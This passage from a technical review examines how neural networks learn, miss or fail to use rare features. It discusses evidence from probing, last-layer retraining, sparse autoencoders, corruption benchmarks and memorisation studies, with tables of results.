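Kang and colleagues examined the activations layer by layer to explain the drift toward the optimal constant. The weights of a trained layer respond mostly to a few directions, and the activations of familiar inputs lie largely along them. Unfamiliar inputs produce activations that align less with these directions, so less of the signal passes through each layer. By the last layers, the biases largely determine the output. When they set the activations at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant.

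Kang and colleagues' theory covers deep networks without biases in the hidden layers. As these networks get deeper and wider, each layer comes close to responding to a single direction. If the activations at any layer have no component in that layer's direction, the network's output is close to zero. Kang and colleagues hypothesize, but do not prove, that this happens with unfamiliar inputs.

The drift toward a constant answer can be useful if that answer is cautious. Kang and colleagues gave networks a reward of 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant choice is to decline. Networks trained to predict these rewards declined more often as images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers, which were never trained with declining as a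 correct answer, almost never declined.

Images deliberately altered to cause mistakes were an exception. They produced larger activations than normal images, and predictions further from the constant. The same happened when a network that estimated people's ages from photographs was given faces covered in random black and white specks. It predicted higher ages as the specks increased. Kang and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the unfamiliar specks activated a familiar feature, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts for new objects.

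### The size of the activations

Both the familiarity hypothesis and the account of the drift suggest that unfamiliar inputs should produce smaller activations. Researchers usually measure activation size as the length of the activation vector just before the last layer. Results from recent studies conflict on whether this prediction holds.

In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) found smaller activations for unfamiliar images even with the ordinary classification loss. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with only two dimensions before the last layer, so that they could plot the activations directly. The activations for photographs of house numbers, which the network had not seen in training, clustered near zero.

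Müller and Hein say that this pattern does not hold generally, and they attribute earlier reports of it mostly to simple networks trained for a very long time. In SwinV2-B, a large image model, the length of the activation vector varied strongly between and within known classes, so a familiar image could easily have smaller activations than an unfamiliar one. Scaling all the vectors to the same length cut the share of NINCO images mistaken for familiar ones from 58.2% to 31.3%, so the vectors' direction still contained much of the information about unfamiliarity.

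Rabinowitz and colleagues also found contradictory claims in the literature. An earlier method, PostMax, relies on the observation that unknown inputs have larger activations, while other papers reported smaller ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pattern.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the networks. In a network with two feature dimensions and ten classes, an image that resembles no class has little room to fall anywhere but near the middle. A model with a thousand dimensions and many reusable detectors can respond strongly to an object outside its classes. The input matters too. Müller and Hein note that plain black or single-coloured images often produce small activations. Kang and colleagues found that activations also shrank in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet when they showed it sketches and artistic renditions, so the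 effect occurs beyond toy networks. But small activations don't reliably indicate that an input contains a feature the network never learned.

### Networks also learn features that predict nothing

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that the fence has no lasting effect on the weights of a linear network, because the updates it causes in cow images and in sheep images cancel out. The paper also proves that the fence does have a lasting effect in a network with ReLU units.

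An example does not change a ReLU unit's weights if the unit outputs zero on it. Early in training, each unit that matters comes to respond mainly to one class. Suppose a unit that supports "cow" is active on 95% of the cow pictures and 5% of the sheep pictures, whether or not there is a fence. Of the 2,500 cow pictures with a fence, 2,375 push the unit's fence weight up, while 125 of the 2,500 sheep pictures with a fence push it down. If the pushes are equally strong, the net effect is an upward push from 2,250 pictures, even though the fence doesn't help distinguish cows from sheep. In a linear network, all 5,000 pictures with a fence would affect the weight, and their pushes would cancel out.

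In the model of Zhang and colleagues, *core* features are enough to classify every example, and *background* features are independent of the label. The core features are unchanged between training and test, but the background features shift from values between 0 and 1 to values between −1 and 0. A two-layer ReLU network learns both kinds, even with weight decay. Its error on data like the training data approaches zero, but its error on the shifted data stays high because negative background values lower the input to each unit, which weakens or switches off its response to the core features.

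Simulations gave similar results with other activation functions and optimisers. To test deep networks, Zhang and colleagues added a red border, unrelated to the label, to CIFAR-10 images. Visualisations of the features that a ResNet learned showed clear differences in colour. This evidence is qualitative, but the experiment is close to the situation in the theory.

They also trained new networks to reproduce the representations of CLIP, a model known for coping well with changes in its data. The copies performed about as well as the originals on familiar data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. Feature contamination could explain this, but the experiment is not a clean test of it, because CLIP's representations probably describe backgrounds as well as objects, so background features may have been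 useful for copying them.

These results show that networks can learn useless features. However, gradient descent cannot learn a feature that never appears in the training data. In the formula of Zhang and colleagues, the gradient update to a feature's weight is proportional to the feature's value in the examples that activate the unit. If the feature is absent from every training example, its value is always zero, and so is the update.

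In the theorem, units for opposite classes also acquire core weights of opposite sign, while their weights for the useless background features grow in the same direction. The network therefore learns to respond to the fence, but its response does not favor either animal.

The same reasoning leads to a different prediction for daylight, which is present in all 10,000 pictures. Units for cows and units for sheep would both acquire positive weights on daylight, so both would lose part of their input at night. The network could then fail to recognise a brown cow in the dark, even if its hide were perfectly visible, because the unit that detects brown hide had come to depend on daylight.

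## Whether rare features are missing from the network or present and unused

A network that classifies a black cow as a sheep may lack any activation that distinguishes black hide, or it may have one that its last layer ignores. If the activation exists, training a new last layer can correct the error and takes little computation. If it doesn't, the earlier layers still have to learn the feature. The feature would be missing if a layer were too narrow or if the network had memorized the noise in its training images of black cows, but present and unused if the imbalance were confined to the last layer.

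### Three tests

*Probing* means freezing a trained network and training a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict a feature from the network's activations. To probe for black hide, one would record the activations for pictures of black animals and animals of other colours, train the classifier on them, and test it on new pictures. The test needs new pictures because a linear classifier with 2,000 activations as input can fit almost any labelling of 100 pictures.

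If a linear probe can predict the feature from a layer's activations, those activations contain information about it. The network may still not use that information, and training may not have put it there, because even untrained layers preserve much of their input. If the probe fails, the feature may still be present in another layer, or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

*Last-layer retraining* is a kind of probing that uses the labels of the original task. It replaces the last layer with one trained on data in which the misleading common feature no longer helps. This produces a working classifier but doesn't identify the features the new layer relies on, so it doesn't show whether, for example, the network recognises black cows by their legs.

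*Fine-tuning* continues training all the weights on a small new dataset. If the network can use the feature afterward, it may already have had the feature or may have learned it from the new examples. A fairer test would also fine-tune a network whose earlier training data lacked the feature, drawing on the same examples, and check whether it needs many more of them than the first network did.

### Birds on the wrong background

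The best-known evidence that features are present but unused comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). One of its datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training pictures.

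They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. They then fitted a new last layer to held-out pictures with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. The table gives each network's accuracy on the combination, or group, where it did worst. Group DRO, the comparison method, trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group and needs group labels for all the training data.

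| Dataset | Misleading feature | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (blond or not) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic or not) | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

However, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background predicts the type of bird in most of the pictures.

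Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* whether methods like group DRO learn better features or only a better last layer. In their Waterbirds runs, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, it was 91.1% with ordinary training and 90% with group DRO. Once both had retrained last layers, no robust training method they tried beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any of the six datasets.

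But these networks may have already learned about birds from ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues also replaced the last layer of the ImageNet network without training the rest on Waterbirds, and got 88.2%. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this only to 92.9%. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of feature learning. The other datasets are better evidence, since training on them improved the features of every model they tried.

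Kirichenko and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which a handwritten 0 or 1 sits above a harder picture. When the digit always matched the label, the networks ignored the harder picture and got every mismatched pair wrong. Yet a linear classifier could still read the harder picture from the activations with high accuracy when it was a 7 or a 9, or a coat or a dress, but not when it was a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label only 99% of the time, the activations contained much more information about the vehicles.

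The Waterbirds results show that common features can go unused, but they leave open whether the same holds for features that are themselves rare, such as the black hide of a cow. Every Waterbirds picture contains a bird, so the bird's shape is a common feature, and only its combination with the wrong background is rare. The network has thousands of pictures from which to learn the shape, compared with 50 from which to learn black hide.

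Work on rare classes bears more directly on whether rare features are missing or unused. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) compared ways of training on classes of very unequal size. Ordinary sampling gave the most useful representations, and rebalancing only the classifier improved accuracy on the rare classes. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) finds that balanced retraining still helps when the first stage of training already corrects for class frequencies. However, good accuracy on a rare class such as goats does not show that the network learned features found only on goats, because it could recognise them by horns and hooves that it learned from sheep.

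### What a new last layer depends on

Researchers were surprised to find that retraining the last layer could help even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that the explanation was *neural collapse*, in which the activations of each training class cluster around an average that the largest group dominates. Held-out examples would not have collapsed this way, so a layer trained on them might be less biased. The experiments did not support this explanation, because collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training.

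The benefit of retraining depended on the balance of the groups in the held-out set. Hill and colleagues found no improvement when that set had the same group proportions as the training set. Two methods that had seemed to work without group labels turned out to rebalance the groups indirectly. One gives each class equal total weight. In CelebA, blond women make up 14% of the pictures and blond men 1%, so weighting blond and non-blond people equally raises the share of blond men from 1% to 3.3%. The other method weights each example by exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigns to the correct label, so examples the network gets wrong count more. With γ = 4, an example at p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one at p = 0.9.

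A feature that is present is therefore cheap to recover only if someone can supply, or pick out, examples in which it matters.

The choice of layer also matters. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear classifiers on earlier layers of frozen networks and compared them with retraining the last layer on the same data. In ResNets, the best earlier layer was more accurate than the retrained last layer by 16.8 percentage points on coloured digits and 6.3 points on the worst group of a celebrity dataset. In vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the difference ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points. So at least in some ResNets, useful information disappears before the last layer, earlier than the attenuation hypothesis predicts. If retraining the last layer fails to recover a feature, the feature may still be present elsewhere in the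 network.

### What training adds and removes

A probe can decode features even from an untrained network, so Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared trained networks with untrained ones. In one set of images, each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. In an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, a linear probe on the last convolutional layer identified the colour perfectly. Shape was harder to decode, and texture harder still. Another set of images showed large letters made up of small letters. Probes on the same layer identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% for guessing.

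Training a network on one feature made that feature easier to decode, unless it was already perfectly decodable. Training also partly removed the features that the task didn't require. Probes decoded them less accurately than before training, but still better than chance.

When colour and shape each fully determined the label, the networks came to represent colour almost perfectly, but shape became less decodable in some layers than before training. The networks also favoured shape over texture. In both cases, the favoured feature had been easier to decode before training, so probing an untrained network can help predict which feature it will favour.

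A further experiment probed a network for both a feature and the individual inputs that make it up. Half of the 32 binary inputs carried an easy, linear feature, and the other half carried a hard one that required combining inputs, as in an odd-or-even rule. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network already relied more on the easy feature when that one matched the label 80% of the time. Probes could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. But probes could still recover a single input from either half with about 80% accuracy.

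The network had kept the information needed to compute the feature, but not the computation itself. This suggests that "missing" means different things for different features. Even random layers pass on a plain colour such as black hide, so a successful probe for it would be little evidence of learning. But the network has to compute whether a cow has an odd number of spots, and if training never builds that computation, a new last layer will not supply it.

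Hermann and Lampinen varied how well features predicted the label and how hard they were to extract, but not how often they appeared. Their results apply most directly to features like the yellow ear tag, which the network doesn't need because brown hide is already enough to predict the label.

### Features lost in pretraining

In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) make the strongest claim that useful features are missing from the network. They ask whether a network pretrained on a mixture of tasks has the features it needs for each one. They assume unlimited pretraining data, so a shortage of examples cannot be the cause of any missing features.

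Yang and colleagues' counterexample has two features, φ_1 and φ_2, and four kinds of example. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a positive label, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a negative one. No straight line separates the two labels, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the least frequent point. If that point is (−1, 0), the rule "positive if φ_1 is above 0.5" classifies the other three correctly without using φ_2. They assume that training keeps only the features that reduce the error, so the network learns only φ_1.

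Suppose we freeze φ_1 and train a new last layer for a single task. One task in the mixture consists of (−1, 0) and the two negative points. The new layer can solve it with the rule "positive if φ_1 is below −0.5", so the network now correctly classifies (−1, 0), which it previously got wrong. In another task, (0, 1) makes up half the examples, and (1, 0) and (−1, 0) make up a quarter each. Here φ_1 is 0 for the negative examples and either 1 or −1 for the positive ones, so no single threshold separates them, and the best linear rule gets 75%. A network trained directly on this task would learn φ_2 and get 100%.

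Yang and colleagues generalise from this counterexample that once a network has encoded a feature, it often fails to learn competing ones. The counterexample shows only that a network could leave out a feature if, as they assume, it keeps no more than it needs. They also exclude networks that fit every training example because, they reason, these would have learned every feature. Zou and colleagues' noise-fitting theory contradicts this, because in their theory the network fits all its rare examples but learns almost nothing of the rare feature. Feature loss may therefore be more widespread than the counterexample suggests.

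In their experiments, they pretrained several ResNet-50s on ImageNet from different random starting points, joined the networks' activations, and trained one linear classifier on the result. Together, these networks had slightly less pretraining than the single network used for comparison. iNaturalist, one of the new datasets, contains photographs of living species.

| Pretraining on ImageNet | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
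|---|---|---|---|
| One network, 450,000 steps | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% |
| Four networks, 100,000 steps each | 78.3% | 42.9% | 76.8% |
| Five networks, 80,000 steps each | 77.8% | 46.2% | 77.1% |

The extra features made no difference on ImageNet but a large one elsewhere. We would expect this if each network had learned a different subset of many features that were interchangeable on ImageNet. Joining four networks also gives the classifier four times as many activations, which may account for some of the gain. But size alone doesn't explain it. Yang and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which a single wider network with as many weights as four ResNet-50s reached 37.3% on iNaturalist, while the four joined together reached 46.6%.

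None of this tracks features during a single training run, so it does not establish that learning one feature *stops* the learning of another. The evidence that fine-tuning cannot restore the lost features is weaker still, because these experiments trained only the last layer. For full fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues rely on an approximation. If the weights move only slightly from w to w′, then

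f(x; w′) ≈ f(x; w) + Σ_j (w′_j − w_j)·∂f/∂w_j

When fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights can be treated as fixed. Fine-tuning then only sets how much of each derivative to add, much as retraining the last layer sets how much of each activation to use. But a ResNet-50 has 23.5 million weights, and so 23.5 million derivatives to combine. Suppose an early layer detects black hide and a later layer drops it. Strengthening the connection that drops it still changes the output, so black hide is present in the derivatives even though it is absent from the final activations. Fine-tuning could then recover a feature that last-layer retraining cannot. If the weights change a lot, the approximation no longer holds.

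Yang and colleagues also cite a comparison of genomic models in which networks trained directly on each task reached an average score of 0.761, and the best pretrained model reached 0.725. Missing features may explain the gap, but the directly trained networks were also larger, with 10.5 million weights against the pretrained model's 1.9 million. Architecture matters too, since two other kinds of directly trained network scored 0.694 and 0.68, below the pretrained model.

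### Why separately trained networks differ

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proposed the *multi-view* argument to explain why networks trained on the same data learn different features. They assume that each class has several features, and that most examples contain all of them but some contain only one.

Suppose 80% of examples contain features A and B, 10% only A and 10% only B. If the random starting weights favour A, the network soon fits the 90% of examples that contain A. Only the remaining 10% give B a strong gradient, and the network may memorise their noise before it learns B. If it does, and there are two classes, it will get about 95% of new examples right, because it will classify about half of the B-only examples correctly by chance. Another network whose starting weights favour B will also get about 95%, but it will make its mistakes on different examples, and the two networks together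 will have both features.

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, tested this account on 20 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They defined features as the main directions of variation in each network's last activations, and treated strongly correlated directions in different networks as the same feature. They then recorded which features each image contained and which networks had learned them.

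A few features were common and many were rare, and the more images contained a feature, the more networks had learned it. Networks that shared more features also tended to make the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found that the networks agreed less on the correct label for images with many features. These images showed unusual objects or viewpoints, and many of their features were rare. This result contradicts the multi-view argument, which implies that images with more features are easier, since every network will have learned at least one of them.

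An alternative proposal is that common examples contain a few common features, while rare examples contain many rare ones, and that a network learns features in proportion to their frequency. In one setting with two classes, a network learns 7 of each class's 20 common features and 3 of its 180 rare ones. A common example contains 5 of the common features, and a rare example contains 10 of the rare ones. If the network guesses at random when it has learned none of an example's features, the proposal's formula gives an accuracy of 96% on common examples and 58% on rare ones. Only about 16% of networks have learned any feature of a given rare example, but the chance that at least one of 20 independent networks has done so is 97%.

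Looking for features only in a network's main directions of variation may exaggerate how much a feature's frequency affects whether the network learns it. These directions are the ones that account for the most variance, and Lampinen and colleagues found that rare features account for less variance even when a network has learned them perfectly. Some rare features that seem to be missing may therefore be present but account for too little variance to be counted.

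### Searching for features without labels

Probing requires someone to decide in advance which feature to look for. Researchers who study language models often use sparse autoencoders instead, which need no labels. As Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, an autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

where x is an activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction from those directions, f lists how strongly each direction is active, and S penalises using many directions at once.

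This loss is an average over examples, so the autoencoder has the same bias towards common features as the network under study. Plain gradient descent updates a dictionary direction only when it is active, so the average update for black hide is again 99 times smaller than for brown, other things being equal. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) correct for this by, roughly, dividing the update by the feature's estimated frequency. They prove that rare and common features then have the same local learning rate, and in tests on synthetic data their method detected rare features with few misses or false alarms.

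Low reconstruction error does not guarantee that an autoencoder's dictionary is complete. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on synthetic data with known features, some of which systematically occurred together. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the autoencoders recovered the full set of features. The learned direction closest to a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with it, below the 0.95 required for a match.

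Results also vary from run to run. Song and colleagues cite cases in which autoencoders trained on the same activations from different starting points shared as little as 30% of their features. With a better design, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features on language-model activations, but consistency still depended on how often the features occurred.

Even within one trained autoencoder, whether a feature appears to be missing can depend on how one searches for it. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that respond to a single word in autoencoders trained on Llama, an open language model. They found almost none when they used the examples that activate each feature most strongly, but 2,872 when they compared the dictionary directions with the model's word vectors. All 2,872 responded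 at least once to the expected word in a sample of text, and removing them lowered the model's score for that word in 88% of cases.

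## How missing rare features cause errors on atypical and noisy examples

A network that has barely learned a rare feature, or has learned it but doesn't use it, can still classify most pictures by their common features. It has difficulty when a picture lacks those common features (an atypical example), when something degrades them (a corrupted example), or when they contradict its label (a mislabelled example).

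### A separate failure for each kind of example

Suppose a tenth of the cows wear a yellow ear tag, every tagged cow is brown, and training stops when brown hide alone makes the network 99.99% confident. Brown hide then adds 9.2 to the logit, and the tag adds at most a tenth of that, 0.92, by the gradient starvation bound. If the two contributions add up, the table shows the network's maximum confidence in "cow". The last column shows the maximum when a white patch also subtracts 2 from the logit.

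| Picture | From hide | From tag | Logit | Confidence | With a white patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged brown cow | 9.2 | 0.92 | 10.1 | over 99.99% | 99.97% |
| Same cow, 90% of the hide signal gone | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.84 | 86% | 46% |
| Same cow, 90% of both signals gone | 0.92 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 73% | 27% |
| Tagged cow of an unfamiliar colour | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 72% | 25% |

The network still gives the corrupted cow in the second row an 86% probability of being a cow, but a white patch that made no difference to the clear picture would now change the answer. If the network had learned the tag as well as the hide, the tag would add 9.2 and the logit would still be 10.1. The tag would prevent this error only if the corruption left it intact. If blur removed 90% of both signals, two well-learned features would give a logit of 1.84, and the white patch would again change the answer.

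The cow of an unfamiliar colour is atypical, and the tag is the only feature the network can use to classify it. The network fails on new black cows for a different reason. It fits all 50 black cows in the training set, but if it does so using noise specific to each example, as in the model of Zou and colleagues, a new black cow gets a logit near zero, and any faint trace of a common feature decides the answer.

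Relying on one feature can also make a network confidently wrong. *Gradient Starvation* calls this excessive invariance, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when the input changes in a way that matters. For example, a network that relies on brown hide would call a brown sheep a cow.

Suppose someone labels a brown cow "sheep". The logit has to be −4.6 for the network to be 99% confident in that label. Brown hide adds 9.2, so the accidental details of the picture have to contribute −13.8. For a black cow, the details have to contribute only 4.6. A new picture is unlikely to contain the same details, so in this simple model one wrong label barely harms the network's classification of other brown cows.

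Wrong labels seem to do more harm in real networks. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, trained networks on sets of 5,000 pictures and found that mislabeling 10% of them lowered accuracy by about 10%, regardless of how typical the pictures were. One reason may be that the details a network uses to fit a wrong label, such as the lighting, also occur in other pictures.

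### Removing or corrupting the common feature

The most direct tests used linear classifiers. In *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006) generated data in which the label depended equally on ten weak features. They also included a strong feature, the sum of the ten multiplied by a number α, plus a little noise. This feature added no information about the label.

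A classifier was trained on 1,000 examples and then tested on data with the strong feature deleted. When α was small, the deletion made no difference. As α grew, the classifier relied more on the strong feature and did much worse without it, although the weak features were still there.

Sutton and colleagues took the idea from Dean Pomerleau, who trained neural networks to drive. One network drove well along a dirt road but swerved from side to side on the way back. It had relied on a ditch that was always on the right during training, and had not learned to steer by the edges of the road, which were harder to detect.

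Globerson and Roweis (2006, *Nightmare at Test Time*) used data with 20 features, one of which affected the label most. The more often they deleted that feature from the test examples, the more mistakes an ordinary linear classifier made. A classifier trained to withstand the loss of any single feature had a roughly constant error rate. Every training example contained every feature, so they tested the effect of a feature's strength, not its frequency.

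Evidence from photographs is less direct. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) looked for visual features whose presence or absence correlated with mistakes by a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The network misclassified 30.9% of purses overall, but 41.8% of those in which a feature that responds to buckles was weak. Calculating from these figures and others in the paper, purses with the weak feature made up about 47% of the total, and the error rate on the rest was 21%, half as high.

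We would expect this result if the network had learned buckles well and other signs of a purse badly, but it is only a correlation. Purses without buckles might also be smaller in the picture or partly hidden. Singla and colleagues also took the buckle feature from a second network and chose it because it predicted mistakes, so the ResNet-50 itself may not have relied on buckles.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test for corrupted inputs. It applies 75 common corruptions to ImageNet pictures. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) used a similar test for CIFAR-10. An ordinary network scored 94.7% on clean images and an average of 72.3% on corrupted ones. Training the network to predict an image's rotation as well as its class left accuracy on clean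 images about the same, but raised accuracy by 11.6% under Gaussian noise and 4.2% under frost.

One explanation is that the rotation task taught the network features that it did not need for clean images but could use when others failed. The experiment did not examine the features, though, and a similar explanation has been questioned before. Researchers had suggested that networks trained on images with altered textures are more robust to corruption because they learn shapes. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) points out that altering textures is also a form of data augmentation, which could itself account for the improvement.

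Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, measured how much each channel in the first stage of a ResNet-18 changed when they corrupted the image. They then switched off either the more stable half of the channels or the less stable half, and refitted the output layer on clean images. Corruption reduced accuracy less when they kept the more stable half.

They also developed a training method that keeps the stable channels and replaces the others with altered copies of them. In a ResNet-50, it reduced the error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.4, but clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. Features that survive corruption evidently help, but these experiments don't show whether ordinary training neglects them because they are rare.

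A network can be fragile even when it has learned every feature. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, prove that gradient descent can give each hidden unit the average of a class's features instead of giving each feature its own unit. Suppose a class has 100 perpendicular features of length 1, and each example contains one of them. A unit whose weights are the sum of all 100 features responds to each with a strength of 1, but its weight vector has length 10. Changing the input by a length of 0.1 in the direction opposite to the weights cancels the response. A unit with only one feature would need a change ten times as large. This weakness applies mainly to deliberate changes, because random noise rarely points in that direction.

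None of these experiments varied the frequency of a feature and then corrupted a more common one. An experiment could do this by training three networks on pictures in which 1%, 10% or 50% of the cows have ear tags, then blurring only the hide in the test pictures. If the blur removed 90% of the hide signal, the starvation bound would limit confidence on tagged cows to 73%, 86% and 99.6% respectively. On clear pictures, the three networks would be almost indistinguishable.

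### Does fitting an atypical example teach its feature?

The noise-fitting theory implies that a network can fit an atypical example and learn nothing useful from it. Feldman's theory assumes coupling, meaning that fitting the example also improves predictions on similar ones. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how often this improvement occurs.

Computing the memorisation scores of 50,000 examples directly, to within about 0.1, would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data, and used the same networks to estimate every example's score. For each example, about 1,400 networks had trained on it and 600 had not, and the difference in the two groups' accuracy on that example estimates its score. The difference in their accuracy on a test picture estimates the training example's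 *influence* on that picture.

About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The memorised examples were therefore useful as a group, even though some were outliers or had wrong labels. But the difference is modest, since removing the random set lowered accuracy about three quarters as much, although it contained only about a third as many memorised examples.

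The influence estimates are stronger evidence of coupling. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorised training example raised the chance of a correct answer on a test example of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test examples affected | Share of the test set | Affected by only one training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
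| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

They then removed all the training examples in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained. Accuracy on the 888 affected test examples fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.54 points, and the 888 examples accounted for 2.38 of those points. Fitting these training examples therefore helped with a few similar pictures and hardly affected any others, as Feldman's theory predicts.

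Some of the pairs are artefacts of data collection. When the influence was above 0.4, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs, so a network could match them by their accidental details. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked very similar without coming from the same set.

We can use a small test set to identify only some of the useful examples. ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures and 50 test pictures per class. In Feldman's Zipf example, a subpopulation with only one training example (a singleton) has an expected frequency of 0.47/n, where n is the size of the training set. At that frequency, the ImageNet test set has about a 2% chance of containing another member, so for nearly all singletons we cannot tell from the test set whether fitting them was useful. We can measure their combined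 effect much better, because small contributions from thousands of subpopulations add up.

The same frequency implies that if every memorised example were a useful singleton with perfect coupling, there would be about 7,500 pairs in ImageNet and 1,700 in CIFAR-100. The actual numbers are 1,641 and 1,015, and near-duplicates inflate the CIFAR-100 figure. The shortfall does not measure coupling directly, because outliers and mislabelled examples have nothing to pair with, and when two training pictures are alike, removing either one has little effect. But it is consistent with the network fitting many atypical examples without learning anything it can use on other examples.

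High influence between two examples does not prove that the network learned the rare feature they share. In the problem Brown and colleagues studied, a learner can store the whole first example from a subpopulation and use it to recognise a second, without knowing which part is the feature. Two photographs of striped cows in similar poses could form a high-influence pair for the same reason. A better test would be whether the network recognises a striped cow in a different pose and against a different background.

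Networks do most of their memorising in the layers before the last one. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its representation and fitted 4,000 new last layers, each to a random 70% of the data. Only 38 examples had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network each time. The frozen representation already placed the memorised examples close to others with the same label. So if a network has fitted pictures of black cows by their noise, retraining only the last layer on the same pictures probably wouldn't undo it.

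Researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "atypical". *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) defines long-tailed examples by unusually strong noise that does not align with the common feature. By that definition, a network can recognise such an example only by memorising its noise, and privacy methods that limit memorisation reduce accuracy most on these examples. But the definition leaves out rare features that recur, like black hide. The high-influence pairs that are not near-duplicates suggest that at least some real atypical examples share something with others.

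### Rare features in new combinations

A memorised feature may be useful even when no test example closely resembles the training example. Zhou and colleagues tested this in October 2025 by training networks to add up the values of three images. Suppose one training example shows a 3, a 4 and an unfamiliar character, and the label is 12. If the network has already learned the digits, it can infer that the character is worth 5 and use that value in other sums. If the example contains two unfamiliar characters, the network can learn only their total from the label. The proof for linear models uses the same reasoning, because most of its examples contain at most one rare feature.

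In the main test, each training example consisted of three handwritten digits. The digits' frequencies ranged from 77,435 appearances of 0 to 955 of 8, and the researchers varied the number of 9s. Every test example contained a 9 in handwriting the network had never seen. Networks that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well, even though they had not seen most of the digit combinations.

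For a more extreme test, Zhou and colleagues took ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, and showed the networks each one only once during training. Each test example contained two of these characters. The table gives the test loss with and without strong weight decay, which kept the networks from memorising the training data completely.

| How the network combines the three images | No weight decay | Strong weight decay |
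|---|---|---|
| Processes them separately, adds the outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes them separately, then a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes them separately, then two layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes them from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Training loss was at most about 0.05 in every case, so the network that mixed the images fitted the training data but could not reuse what it had memorised. Weight decay also restricts a network in other ways, so the difference between the columns may not come from memorisation alone.

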